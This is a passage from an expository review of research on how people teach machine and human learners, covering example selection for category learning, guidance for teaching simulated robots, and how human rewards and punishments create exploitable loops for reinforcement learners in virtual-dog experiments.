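An easier start made a large difference when the examples also varied in irrelevant ways. In another task, students sorted cartoon demons into "Old World" and "New World". Horn height determined the answer, but the demons also varied at random in eye size, lightness and whether they had a nose. Students with the easier start scored 69%, and the others scored 49%, no better than guessing. With a larger difference in horn height, the scores were 98% and 67%. But the advantage disappeared when Pashler and Mozer told all the students halfway through training that horn height determined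 the answer. Students with the easier start then scored 70% and the others scored 75%, which wasn't a significant difference.

This supports the claim that clear examples help people find the right feature. It fits less well with the claim that borderline examples are best once the feature is known, since they worked no better than the easier start. Pashler and Mozer discuss Khan and colleagues' model but prefer a different explanation, in which learners keep an imprecise record of how well each feature predicts the category and a large contrast stands out from the noise. Starting with easy examples may also do more than help people find the right feature. In experiments with sounds, *The Benefits of Fading in Perceptual Learning* (2017) found that gradually increasing the difficulty helped more than pointing out the relevant features could explain.

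In *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*, Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017) report that researchers have found, in many species, that starting with easy examples helps with harder ones later. Spiering and Ashby had reported in 2008 that people could benefit from starting with hard examples, but Edmunds and colleagues didn't find this benefit.

All of these researchers designed the lessons themselves. *Teaching by Examples* (Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues, 1997), the study in which teachers preferred semicircles far from the boundary, also tested lessons that followed the teachers' usual order. People typically began with several ideal members of the category, then showed an ideal non-member, and finished with borderline cases. In an experiment with 60 people, lessons in this order led to more efficient learning than lessons that emphasised the borders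 or took one feature at a time. Starting with clear examples can therefore be a good way to teach human learners.

The evidence for language models is less favourable. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic problems, changing only the order of the problems. Training from easy to hard had no consistent advantage over training in random order. For example, the smallest Llama model tested solved 3% of the longest problems in one arithmetic set before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after training from easy to hard.

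Mordig and colleagues studied further training of models that had already learned language. Elgaar and Amiri (*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, 2026) studied the earlier stage, where a model learns from a huge body of text. They sorted the text by simple measures, such as the age at which people usually learn its words. This made training steadier for small models, but the benefit shrank as the models got larger.

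### Do other teachers go from easy to hard?

The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) found very little research on how non-experts design a curriculum. The closest later test of the graspability results is *Does active learning lead to better teaching of novel perceptual categories?* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2024).

Eighty adults in Budapest learned to tell which of two television channels an antenna received. The antennas were circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line drawn through them. For half the participants, only one of these features determined the channel, and for the other half both did. Each participant then designed six examples for somebody who would supposedly take the same test later.

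The teachers mostly designed antennas near the extremes. Those with the harder rule may have done this because they were unsure where the boundary was, but those with the one-feature rule did it too, even though most of them knew their boundary very precisely. Stanciu and Fiser conclude that the teachers were too cautious, although no learners saw the examples.

These antennas did have an irrelevant feature, so the experiment doesn't directly test Khan and colleagues' prediction. But the teachers controlled both features. They could have made two antennas with the same irrelevant feature, just on either side of the boundary, which would have made c zero and removed the reason for keeping the examples far apart. They generally didn't do this. The irrelevant feature varied about as much as the relevant one.

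Stanciu and Fiser also saw no consistent movement from easy to hard examples in teaching, even though some participants had learned that way. Half of the participants had chosen their own examples while learning, and those with the one-feature rule had started with extreme antennas and later moved close to the boundary. The preference for clear examples has therefore held up better than the gradual approach to the boundary.

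People don't always choose extreme examples when they teach. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to teach trainees to identify three species of alien, each of which varied along a single scale. The adults saw and picked examples from one species at a time. When they could show only one alien, they chose the middle one most often (26% of choices), but their choices overall weren't reliably closer to the middle than random ones. When they could show two or three, they spread them out towards the ends. The people with the graspability cards saw both categories at once and had to convey the boundary between them, which may be why so many of them started at an end instead of with a typical graspable object.

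A curriculum can also consist of whole tasks. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* (2018), Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people recruited online to prepare a virtual dog for the command "move the bag to the yellow room". They could choose from 94 simpler or related tasks, such as moving to a yellow room or moving a bag to a red one. A program then trained the dog on the chosen tasks with rewards and punishments. The analysis covers 80 people, each of whom watched the dog train and revised their curriculum at least once.

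People favoured the simplest rooms, where they could teach one idea at a time, and complex rooms that resembled the final task. Their curricula reduced the feedback the dog needed to learn the final command by more than randomly chosen curricula did. Peng and colleagues also counted the feedback on the preparatory tasks. With one of their three training programs, which gave correct feedback on about half of the dog's actions, the human curricula still took less feedback in total than teaching the final command directly. But they took more than the random curricula did.

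Peng and colleagues then changed the learner to suit the teachers. Most people had concentrated on commands that mentioned a bag or a yellow room, so the researchers made the dog expect the final task to involve the ideas that had come up most often. The dog then needed less feedback to learn from the same human curricula.

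## Teaching a simulated robot to recognise an angry face

Peng and colleagues adapted the learner to the people teaching it. Cakmak and Thomaz instead gave people *teaching guidance*, their term for instructions on how to teach a particular learner. These instructions describe what makes an example informative for that learner, so they work for every concept of the same type.

### Teaching Simon what a house is

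The idea grew out of an earlier experiment. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach the word "house" to Simon, a robot with a humanlike head, arms and torso. The teachers made each figure from two paper cut-outs, which varied in shape, colour and size. A house was any figure with a pink triangle above a square, regardless of the size of either piece or the colour of the square. For each figure, the teacher either told Simon whether it was a house or asked Simon to say whether it was.

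Five well-chosen figures are enough to eliminate every other rule Simon considered, but only 6 of the 24 people had eliminated them all by the time they stopped. Nearly everyone started with a house, and most of the houses they showed were informative. However, only two people showed a house that changed all three irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the figures that weren't houses were as informative as they could have been.

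Another 20 people taught a simulated Simon two concepts, first "house" and then "ice cream". Eight of them gave Simon enough information to identify "house" exactly. Before the second concept, the researchers asked half of the 20 to use as few examples and questions as possible. Only 2 of these 10 gave enough information to identify "ice cream" exactly, apparently because the others stopped too early.

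The other ten people were told the best strategy in plain words. Three of them gave examples that fully determined the concept, and only one did so in five examples. But their lessons started much better. Over the first five examples, Simon's average score for recognising the concept was 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.52 for the people who were only asked to be efficient and 0.82 for a perfect teacher. A common mistake was to show a second wrong value for the same feature instead of moving on to the next feature. For example, showing Simon an orange cone teaches it nothing new once it has learned that a green cone doesn't count as an ice cream.

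### Four examples out of 65,536

For the 2014 experiments, Cakmak and Thomaz used cartoon faces on a web page. Each face had up to 16 features, each with two possible values, which allows up to 65,536 different faces. A face was angry if the outer ends of its brows were raised and its mouth turned down, whatever its other features were.

A conjunction is a rule that requires several features to have particular values. For each of the 16 features, it can require one value, require the other, or ignore the feature, so there are 3^16 possible rules, or about 43 million. All of them are in the learner's version space at the start.

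The best lesson, which Goldman and Kearns worked out, begins with any angry face. Each of its 16 features may or may not matter, so 2^16 rules are possible. The teacher then reverses all 14 irrelevant features at once. The new face is still angry, so none of the 14 can matter, and only four rules are left. Finally, the teacher shows one near-miss for each relevant feature, a face that would be angry if not for that feature. Each near-miss halves the number of remaining rules.

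The simulated robot classified a face only if all the remaining rules gave the same answer for it, and otherwise answered "Not sure". The last column of the table follows from this.

| Face shown | Rules left | Faces the robot can classify |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 43,046,721 | None |
| An angry face | 65,536 | Only the one it has seen |
| An angry face with the other 14 features reversed | 4 | 25% |
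| The same face with different brows (not angry) | 2 | 75% |
| The same face with only the mouth changed (not angry) | 1 | 100% |

The best lesson therefore takes two more examples than there are relevant features. That means 4 examples for the angry face and 10 for a face called Humpty Dumpty, which had eight relevant features. (If every feature matters, only one face fits the concept, and the lesson is one example shorter.)

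Small departures from this lesson can make it much less efficient. A teacher who reverses the irrelevant features one at a time needs 17 examples for the angry face instead of 4. A face with both the wrong brows and the wrong mouth shows only that at least one of them matters, so it rules out one of the last four rules instead of two.

The value of a lesson also depends on how the learner answers. Simon gave the answer that most of the remaining rules produced, so it could classify every figure correctly after the first two examples of the best lesson. The cautious robot in the face experiment can classify only a quarter of the faces after two examples.

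### Teaching with and without instructions

Cakmak and Thomaz recruited 160 people online, and each taught the robot one of four concepts. The faces had either 8 or 16 features, of which between two and eight mattered. The cover story was that the robot had to deliver medicine to people it would recognise by their faces. Teachers built a face by clicking on its features, and then either showed it to the robot or tested the robot on it. The web page highlighted the relevant features and supplied the correct label, so teachers couldn't mislabel a face.

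Half of the people received no advice on teaching but could earn extra money by training the best robot with the fewest examples. Of these 80 people, 17 taught the robot the exact concept, and only one did it with the fewest possible examples. That person described the best lesson, which is to show "examples of everything changing but the key elements" and then change those elements. Another 18 people described parts of this lesson. Sixteen mentioned testing the robot and teaching it the faces it wasn't sure about, which is sensible but slow.

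The other 80 people received step-by-step instructions for giving the best lesson. This time 41 gave examples that fully identified the concept, 17 of them using the fewest possible. After that minimum number of examples, the robot's average accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.39 when the teachers were unguided. The guided lessons also took less time.

Even so, 39 of the 80 people failed with the instructions in front of them. But 57 people reported no problems with the instructions, so at least 16 thought everything had gone well when they hadn't finished teaching the concept. With Humpty Dumpty, the robot's answers would have given little warning, because a robot can classify over 99% of faces even if its teacher forgets one of the eight near-misses but does everything else right.

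The task is also somewhat artificial, because anyone who can follow the recipe already knows which features matter and could tick them on a list. It would be more useful to know whether guidance helps with concepts that people recognise but can't easily put into a rule.

### Polar bears and mouse gestures

For those concepts, Cakmak and Thomaz used the *borderline heuristic*, a rule of thumb they adapted from work by MacGregor in 1988. It favours examples close to the boundary between categories. They first tried it on 40 new people teaching faces, advising them to make the angry faces as varied as possible and the other faces almost angry. This advice describes every example in the best lesson, but not how many to give or in what order. These people taught better than the unguided teachers in the first experiment, but not as well as those given step-by-step instructions. Several complained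 that they didn't know when to switch or stop.

In the next experiment, 40 people taught the robot to tell polar bears from other animals by choosing from 50 photographs. The robot used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new photo the same label as the most similar photo it has been shown. The instructions explained that it judged similarity only by colours and where they appeared in the picture. Half the teachers were also advised to choose varied photos that were easy to confuse with the other category.

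Unguided teachers concentrated on a few typical polar bears. Guided teachers chose more varied photos, with more animals in snow, as well as seals against a blue sea like the one in some of the bear photos. After five photos, the guided teachers' learners were more accurate, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). By the end of the lessons, this advantage had disappeared and both groups' learners were nearly perfect. There were only 50 photos, so people could make up for poor choices by showing more of them. The test also included the photos a teacher had shown, so showing more raised the score directly. Guided teachers still needed fewer photos and less time.

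The borderline heuristic isn't the best strategy for this learner. Two photos would have been enough to classify all the others correctly, and they weren't the two closest to the boundary. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, as for the support vector machine that learned about tomatoes, two distant examples can work as well as two adjacent ones.

In the last experiment, another 40 people taught a computer to recognise the Greek letter alpha drawn with a mouse. They drew all the examples themselves, including those that weren't alphas. The learner was again a nearest-neighbour classifier, tested on drawings of seven letters by 20 other people. Half of the teachers were told to draw varied alphas and near-misses. These teachers finished sooner, and their learners were significantly more accurate at the end. None of the teachers could run through the test items one by one, so this experiment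 is better evidence for the heuristic than the polar bear one.

Some unguided teachers also thought of using borderline examples. When asked about their strategy, 4 of the 20 in the alpha experiment and 2 of the 20 in the polar bear experiment fully described the heuristic.

### Why people chose poor examples

Cakmak and Thomaz blame the poor lessons partly on people not knowing how the learner works. They considered explaining it, but thought that version spaces would take too long to teach and that most people still couldn't work out the best lesson. An explanation can help with simpler learners. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, asked people to teach a robot which car prices were acceptable. More people gave the shortest possible lesson after seeing ideal lessons for other prices, and an explanation of why those lessons work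 helped more. Without the explanation, some people copied the pattern of the ideal lessons.

People may also assume that the learner learns like a person. Many of the unguided teachers changed the faces one feature at a time, which would help a human who can't keep track of 14 changes at once. Others started with typical or easy examples, much like the teachers with the graspability cards. Several guided teachers chose a panda as an animal easily confused with a polar bear, even though the two animals' colours weren't similar by the learner's measure. But the face experiment can't show that people were thinking of a human learner, because each click changed a single feature, so changing one at a time was also the least work.

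Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, found clearer signs of this assumption. They asked 100 people to take 30 phone photos of each of three household objects, such as boxes of cereal, to train a neural network to tell them apart. Some people believed the network would read the names on the packets. But thinking of human vision also helped, because 77 people varied their photos in ways that matter to a machine too, such as distance and angle. The other 23 didn't vary them at all, and a few thought the photos ought to look alike.

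Testing didn't necessarily reveal the problem. Thirty people tested their network on photos with no variation, and most people kept the same strategy when they trained it again. *How do People Train a Machine?* (Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2021) reports a related experiment with hand-drawn sketches, in which some inherent properties of neural networks confused novices.

The third cause, limited memory, explains many of the failures among people who had the recipe. They usually managed the two angry faces, but then had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. All 14 people who said they had trouble following the steps mentioned this part. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a page that stores earlier examples would help. Explaining the learner better probably wouldn't help, since these teachers already knew what to do.

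Cakmak and Thomaz acknowledge that the unguided lessons may be optimal for some other learner, but this is hard to test without specifying the learner. People are the obvious candidate, but none of these experiments tried the lessons on them.

### Letting the learner choose some of the examples

If people struggle with near-misses, the learner can ask about them instead. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) works out how to divide the task between teacher and learner. With six two-valued features, a learner that can only ask questions needs at least 10 questions, and might need 64 if it has to try every item to find one that belongs. If it starts with one positive example, it can change each feature in turn and needs only six questions.

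The learner can't safely change several features at once, because if the answer is no, it won't know which of them mattered. The teacher knows which features matter and can reverse all the irrelevant ones in one step. Learning the angry face would take 16 questions if the teacher gave only the first face, but two if the teacher also gave the second.

Ten people tried this with the paper shapes. They gave two positive examples as instructed, then pressed a button marked "Any questions?" until the learner had none left. All ten gave enough examples to identify the concept, using the smallest possible number or close to it. Another ten had no instructions and could use the button however they liked, and they didn't find the best lesson. The groups were small, but the result fits the memory explanation, because the learner kept track of what it had already asked.

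Suh and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on a larger scale, with 481 people. In the first task, any price up to $19,000 was acceptable, so two prices were enough to teach the limit. In the second, acceptable prices ran from $1,260 to $1,360, and teaching both limits took four prices. When the computer chose every price, it needed 14 answers in the first task and 26 in the second. In the mixed version, the person could start with up to two prices in the first task or four in the second, and the computer then asked about others until it had determined which prices were acceptable.

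| Who chose the prices | Upper limit: shortest lesson | Upper limit: stopped too early | Range: shortest lesson | Range: stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 12 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 37 | 22 of 37 |
| The person, then the computer | 19 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 12 of 31 | 0 of 31 |

The mixed lessons used 6.6 prices on average for the limit and 13.1 for the range. Ideal lessons became more common partly because the computer ended the lesson as soon as it had learned the concept. When people taught the limit alone, 20 of the 38 began with the two ideal prices, but 8 of them then added more.

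Khan and colleagues predicted that teachers will start at the boundary if the examples have no irrelevant features. A price has none, and more than half of these 20 teachers started at the boundary, whereas nobody did with the graspability cards. This supports the prediction, though the instructions also stressed that even one dollar over the limit was too much.

The number of labels doesn't fully measure effort. In the range task, people gave about 17 labels a minute when the computer chose the prices and fewer than 3 when they chose their own, so the lessons took about a minute either way. People also mislabelled more of the computer's questions (4%) than their own examples (2.2%). A single wrong label can mislead this kind of learner, but the comparison leaves out the 59 people who made such a mistake.

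Sharing the choice of examples between teacher and learner can also backfire. *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (2021) analyses a learner that asks for a label and receives a contrasting example with it. The learner's question limits which contrasting examples the teacher can offer. A teacher who always picks the contrasting example that helps most at that moment can do much worse than the best teacher, and in some cases the learner would do better without contrasting examples.

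More recent systems use language models to help the teacher. In *DuetML* (Kawabe and Sugano, 2024), twelve people without machine learning experience trained an image classifier, half of them with an assistant built on GPT-4o that suggested categories and images. Five practitioners judged that the assisted group's category names fitted the task better, but the two groups rated their own results about equally. As with the face recipe, people were poor judges of how well they had taught.

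A language model can also write the near-misses. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a learner whose rule for a sandwich is "two slices of bread with meat in between". It is useful for that learner to ask whether grilled cheese counts. The paper's system looks for sentences that fit the learner's current rule but that a language model would label differently, and asks the person to decide.

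Eighteen people used it to label either emotions in sentences from tales or topics in business reviews. For 16 of them, the learner matched their labels better when its training included the generated sentences. The average score rose from 0.52 to 0.72 out of 1. Some of this gain may come from just having more labelled sentences, because the comparison removed the generated ones without replacing them.

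Some participants also changed their minds about what a label meant after seeing the near-misses. One decided that "service" in a review should cover remarks about the staff. Unlike the people teaching the angry face, who had a fixed target, these participants were still working out what they wanted to teach.

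## Training a virtual dog with rewards and punishments

The teachers described so far chose examples for a learner. People also teach by reacting to what a learner does, as when a puppy sits and its owner gives it a biscuit. In this kind of teaching, called evaluative feedback, the learner chooses the action and the teacher chooses only the reward or punishment that follows. The learner can learn different things from the same reward, depending on how it interprets the reward.

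### Incentives and signals

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared two hypotheses about what teachers expect of learners. The first is that teachers use feedback as an incentive. They expect the learner to seek as many rewards and as few punishments as possible, and should therefore make the target behaviour the most rewarding. The second is that teachers use feedback to signal whether an action was right or wrong. For example, a toddler who gets sweets for using the toilet could conclude that the toilet is a good source of sweets, or that using it is the correct thing to do.

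Ho and colleagues built learners of both types. A reward-maximising learner uses ordinary reinforcement learning, with the teacher's feedback as the reward. A signal-reading learner considers many policies that the teacher might want and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | feedback so far) ∝ P(π*) · ∏ P(f | s, a, π*).

Here π* is a possible target policy, f is the feedback for taking action a in state s, and the product runs over all the feedback so far. In the live-training experiments, f ranged from −1 to 1, and the learner assumed feedback f was e^(2f) times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. If an action had seemed equally likely to be right or wrong, a reward of 1 raised the learner's probability that it was right to 88%, and a reward of 0.5 raised it to 73%. Zero feedback left the probability unchanged.

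Both types of learner respond alike when there is only one choice to teach, such as whether to press a lever, but they can respond differently when the target behaviour takes several steps.

### A dog that never goes home

Suppose a dog stands two steps from a house and its owner wants it to go in. She gives it +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. A dog that treats these numbers as signals of right and wrong will learn to step forward, and will go into the house.

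For a reward-maximising dog with a discount factor of 0.9, going home is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. But the rewards stop once it is inside. It could instead step forward, step back and repeat. If L is the value of doing this forever, then

L = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × L, so L = 0.55/0.19 ≈ 2.9.

The dog therefore never goes home. Its owner has created a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of actions that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain in reward. She can fix this by punishing the step back more severely, or by rewarding only the final step.

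| First step forward | Step into the house | Step back | Value of going home | Value of looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| +1 | +1 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last row works for a reward maximiser but tells a signal-reading dog nothing about the first step.

A loop with a net gain doesn't always trap the learner. If the penalty for stepping back is 0.8, each loop still gains 0.2 before discounting, but looping forever is worth only 1.5, so the dog goes home. The break-even penalty is about 0.71. In their formal analysis, Ho and colleagues therefore count a loop only if it is worth more than the target behaviour. They show that a reward maximiser can't learn the target behaviour from fixed feedback containing such a loop, because it will always end up preferring the loop.

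The discount factor matters too. With a penalty of 0.5, looping is better than walking straight home only if the discount factor is above about 0.82. A dog that considers only the next reward chooses +1 over −0.5 and walks straight home.

### Feedback on single steps

The experiments used a yard made of a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should go up two tiles and then right two to reach the house. The other four tiles are a garden, which it should avoid.

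In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 different dogs take one step each, which together covered every possible move. They responded to each step on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). Since every dog was new, the slider settings show how each person would reward or punish each move.

Ho and colleagues looked for loops that would give a dog a net positive reward. They counted a loop through the garden only if the person who gave the feedback had said a dog would prefer that mix of scolding and praise to nothing. Even so, 36 of the 39 people created at least one loop that counted. One loop, which follows most of the path and then cuts back through the garden to the start, earned an average of +1.20, slightly more than a full helping of treats. The researchers also calculated how a far-sighted reward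 maximiser, with a discount factor of 0.99, would respond to each person's feedback. It would go round in a loop for 38 of the 39 people.

The slider mixed shocks and treats, which could be seen as natural incentives, with scolding and praise, which could be seen as natural signals. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could use only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half only words. Separating the two kinds of feedback made almost no difference. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal one.

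These results are strong evidence against the incentive hypothesis, but they support the signal hypothesis less directly. Only 15 of the original 39 people were in a group that rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. A reward maximiser could collect praise by pacing up and down the path, and a learner that treated praise as a signal would conclude that both directions were right. Most of these 16 had correctly described the goal as getting to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or assumed that it could already tell path from garden.

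### Feedback for a dog that improves

People might reward small steps at first and withdraw the rewards later, as a parent might stop praising a child for using a spoon. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog for eight "days". The dog followed a script, so whatever the person did, it improved over the first five days, performed perfectly on the next two, and took the long loop through the garden on the eighth.

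The loop still earned an average of +0.67 on the last day. In the first report of this experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found a net gain for 24 of the 37 people. Failure to notice the dog's progress doesn't explain this, since people's daily ratings of its ability correlated with its actual ability at about 0.95 on average.

Another 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before taking the loop. By then, the dog earned an average of only +0.19 for the loop, which wasn't clearly different from zero. People had gradually reduced their rewards for correct steps as the dog kept succeeding, but they hadn't stopped giving them. This experiment tested only one loop, and a dog could still have earned a net reward from others.

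### Training dogs that really learn

In these experiments, nobody saw a dog take advantage of the feedback. People in the third set of experiments could have seen this, because their learners responded to each reward and punishment. Across three versions of the experiment, 540 people each trained one learner for ten days. A day ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps.

Four types of learner maximised reward. Two learned by trial and error, and two had an accurate map of the yard and could plan ahead. Within each pair, one started by assuming that untried actions were worth little and the other that they were worth a lot. Another two types read feedback as a signal of what the teacher wanted, and they started with different beliefs about what that might be.

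The researchers first used simulated teachers to check that ten days were enough for training. A simulated teacher that punished mistakes but rewarded only the final step could train all six types, while one that rewarded every correct step could reliably train only the signal readers.

The human teachers' results followed much the same pattern as the simulated signallers'. They taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting signal-reading dogs into the house. The reward-maximising dogs often walked back and forth outside, collecting praise. Those that could plan ahead were harder to train than those that relied on trial and error, because they were better at finding such loops.

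Teachers didn't remove the loops when dogs began to exploit them. In the first version, people reduced their rewards for correct steps along the path by about 0.01 a day on a scale from −1 to 1, but the reduction was no larger for reward maximisers than for signal readers. They even gave somewhat larger rewards to the dogs that could plan. The results were similar when the dogs never made random moves, which should have made the looping easier to notice, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

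This comparison covers only rewards for correct steps, but a teacher can also break a loop by punishing backward steps more. If people tried that, they didn't do it enough to stop the looping.

Real dogs and children are good at getting rewards, so why don't they exploit their teachers all the time? Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people learn more from feedback when they treat it as information. A girl who shares her toys only to earn her father's praise has no reason to share when he is away, but if she takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she can keep sharing without him. If they are right, using feedback as a signal is a sensible way to teach people, though these experiments involved no real children or dogs.

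### Do teachers expect a short-sighted learner?

Teachers might also create loops because they assume the learner wants rewards but doesn't think ahead. Such a learner would walk straight home in the two-step example, just as a signal reader would. In the first experiment, 35 of the 39 people said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, which is some evidence against this explanation. But someone can believe a dog has that preference without expecting it to plan such a sequence.

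Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*. They reasoned that if several learners are equally easy for an ideal teacher to teach but not for people, the ones people teach best are probably most like the learner they imagine they are teaching.

The yard was a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog started next to the door and had to learn to head for it from every tile. A dog that goes straight through the door never visits the other tiles, so the best strategy is to lure it to the left end with small rewards and punishments, then teach it to go right from each tile. An ideal teacher needs 11 steps on average. Chuang and colleagues prove that this number is the same for every learner in the study if the teacher can give feedback of any size.

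The analysis covers 305 people, who each trained three dogs for up to 40 steps per dog. A "brain scanner" let them see the dog's current preferences and how the feedback they were considering would change those preferences.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0 | 56% |
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.1 | 51% |
| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.45 | 42% |
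| Reward maximiser, discount factor 0.9 | 28% |
| Signal reader | 35% |

People did best with a learner that maximized only its next reward. They did significantly better with it than with the learner that read rewards and punishments as signals. Successful lessons averaged 17 to 19 steps for every type of learner. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be short-sighted.

The task may have been unfair to the signal reader, though. To get the dog away from the door, the teacher has to reward steps in the wrong direction, which amounts to giving false signals and later taking them back. The signal reader in this study is also slow to adjust because it adds up all the feedback for an action, so two treats for going left take two equally strong punishments to cancel. The reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0, by contrast, gives the latest feedback a weight of 90%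 and everything before it only 10%.

An earlier version of the study with the same title, by Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), suggests that this difference matters. It covers 749 people, apparently including the later paper's 305, and adds a learner that averages all the feedback it has received for each action. People succeeded with only about 26% of these dogs, compared with about 49% of the dogs that had a discount factor of 0 and mostly followed the latest feedback. These figures exclude dogs that learned suspiciously fast by luck. Both kinds of dog ignore future rewards, so short-sightedness alone doesn't make a learner easy to teach. People seem to do best when each reward or punishment has a quick and predictable effect.

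The earlier version also tested whether the brain scanner's preview helped. People who had it needed somewhat fewer steps when they succeeded, but didn't succeed significantly more often. As with the angry faces, seeing what the learner currently believed wasn't enough for people to know what to do next.

### Algorithms designed for human feedback

Computer scientists had come across these habits years earlier, when they first let people train reinforcement learners. *Social is special* describes the early results as very disappointing. The machines often unlearned what people had taught them or picked up unwanted behaviour that the trainers didn't notice.

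In *Sophie's Kitchen*, a video game from the MIT Media Lab, people trained a simulated robot. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that players used rewards both to judge what the robot had just done and to point it towards what it should do next. An ordinary learner treats every reward as feedback on past actions, even one meant as a hint. When the researchers gave people a separate way to guide the robot, its learning improved on several measures. They also tried making the robot's state of learning more visible and having it respond to its errors (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005).

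Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, add that people adjust their feedback as they form an idea of how the robot learns. People hardly adjusted in the dog experiments, but there they would have had to realise that the dog was collecting rewards on purpose, which is much harder than noticing that a learner is slow or confused.

Later researchers changed how the algorithm interprets feedback. In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the learner trains a model to predict what feedback a person would give for each action, then picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. On the two-step path, it would predict +1 for going forward and −0.5 for going back, so it would go home. TAMER avoids loops by ignoring future rewards, but Ho and colleagues note that this makes a learner worse at working out what to do in situations its teacher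 hasn't covered.

Griffith and colleagues instead treated feedback as a label marking an action as right or wrong. Their 2013 algorithm, Advise, estimates the probability that each action is right and combines this estimate with what the learner finds out for itself. If a trainer is right 80% of the time, one reward raises this estimate from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, describes the main theoretical contribution of this work as recognizing that human feedback isn't an ordinary reward.

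The COACH algorithm starts from the observation that people judge an action against how well the learner usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), by MacGlashan and colleagues, models feedback as the *advantage* of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the action's value, as before, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does in state s. Suppose that a dog can go towards the house, which is worth 10, or into the garden, which is worth 6. If it chooses each half of the time, the average is 8, so going towards the house deserves +2 and going into the garden −2. Once it chooses the house 90% of the time, the average is 9.6, and the feedback should be +0.4 and −3.6. When it always chooses the house, praise should stop altogether.

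COACH uses the feedback directly to make the action more or less likely. When praise fades, the learner stops changing, whereas an algorithm that treats feedback as a reward may lower its estimate of the action's value. The people who trained the scripted dog reduced their praise as it improved, as this model predicts. But they were still giving some praise after a week of perfect behaviour, so the advantage only approximates the feedback people give.

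*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH eventually settles on a policy if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage. The proof does not address whether people give that kind of feedback.

A trainer's silence can also carry information. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) point out that some trainers say nothing when the learner acts correctly, while others say nothing when it makes a mistake. Suppose a trainer rewards 80% of right actions and punishes 20% of wrong ones. If right and wrong actions were equally likely beforehand, an action met with silence is 80% likely to be wrong. If the trainer instead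 rewards 20% of right actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, an action met with silence is 80% likely to be right.

Loftin and colleagues designed algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account. In their user studies, people used various strategies, and the algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as a number to maximise. Each situation in the task had a right action, and the learner's choices didn't affect what came next, so there were no loops to exploit and the improvement came from interpreting the feedback better. The signal-reading learner in the dog experiments couldn't interpret feedback this way because it ignored silence.

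In some recent work, people no longer react to a learner in real time. For *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded clips of behaviour, and the researchers used the ratings to train reward models, which then trained new agents. Because the clips were fixed, the raters couldn't gradually withdraw praise or respond to a learner's progress. Judging and training are usually also separate when people compare AI answers. The raters often gave different ratings to clips that the task's own reward function scored about equally. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people care about things the reward function leaves out, although inconsistent rating could also contribute.

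A single reward can still mean several things. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that feedback may concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference or how much help a person wants. It recommends that systems distinguish between these.

### How people would help if they could do anything

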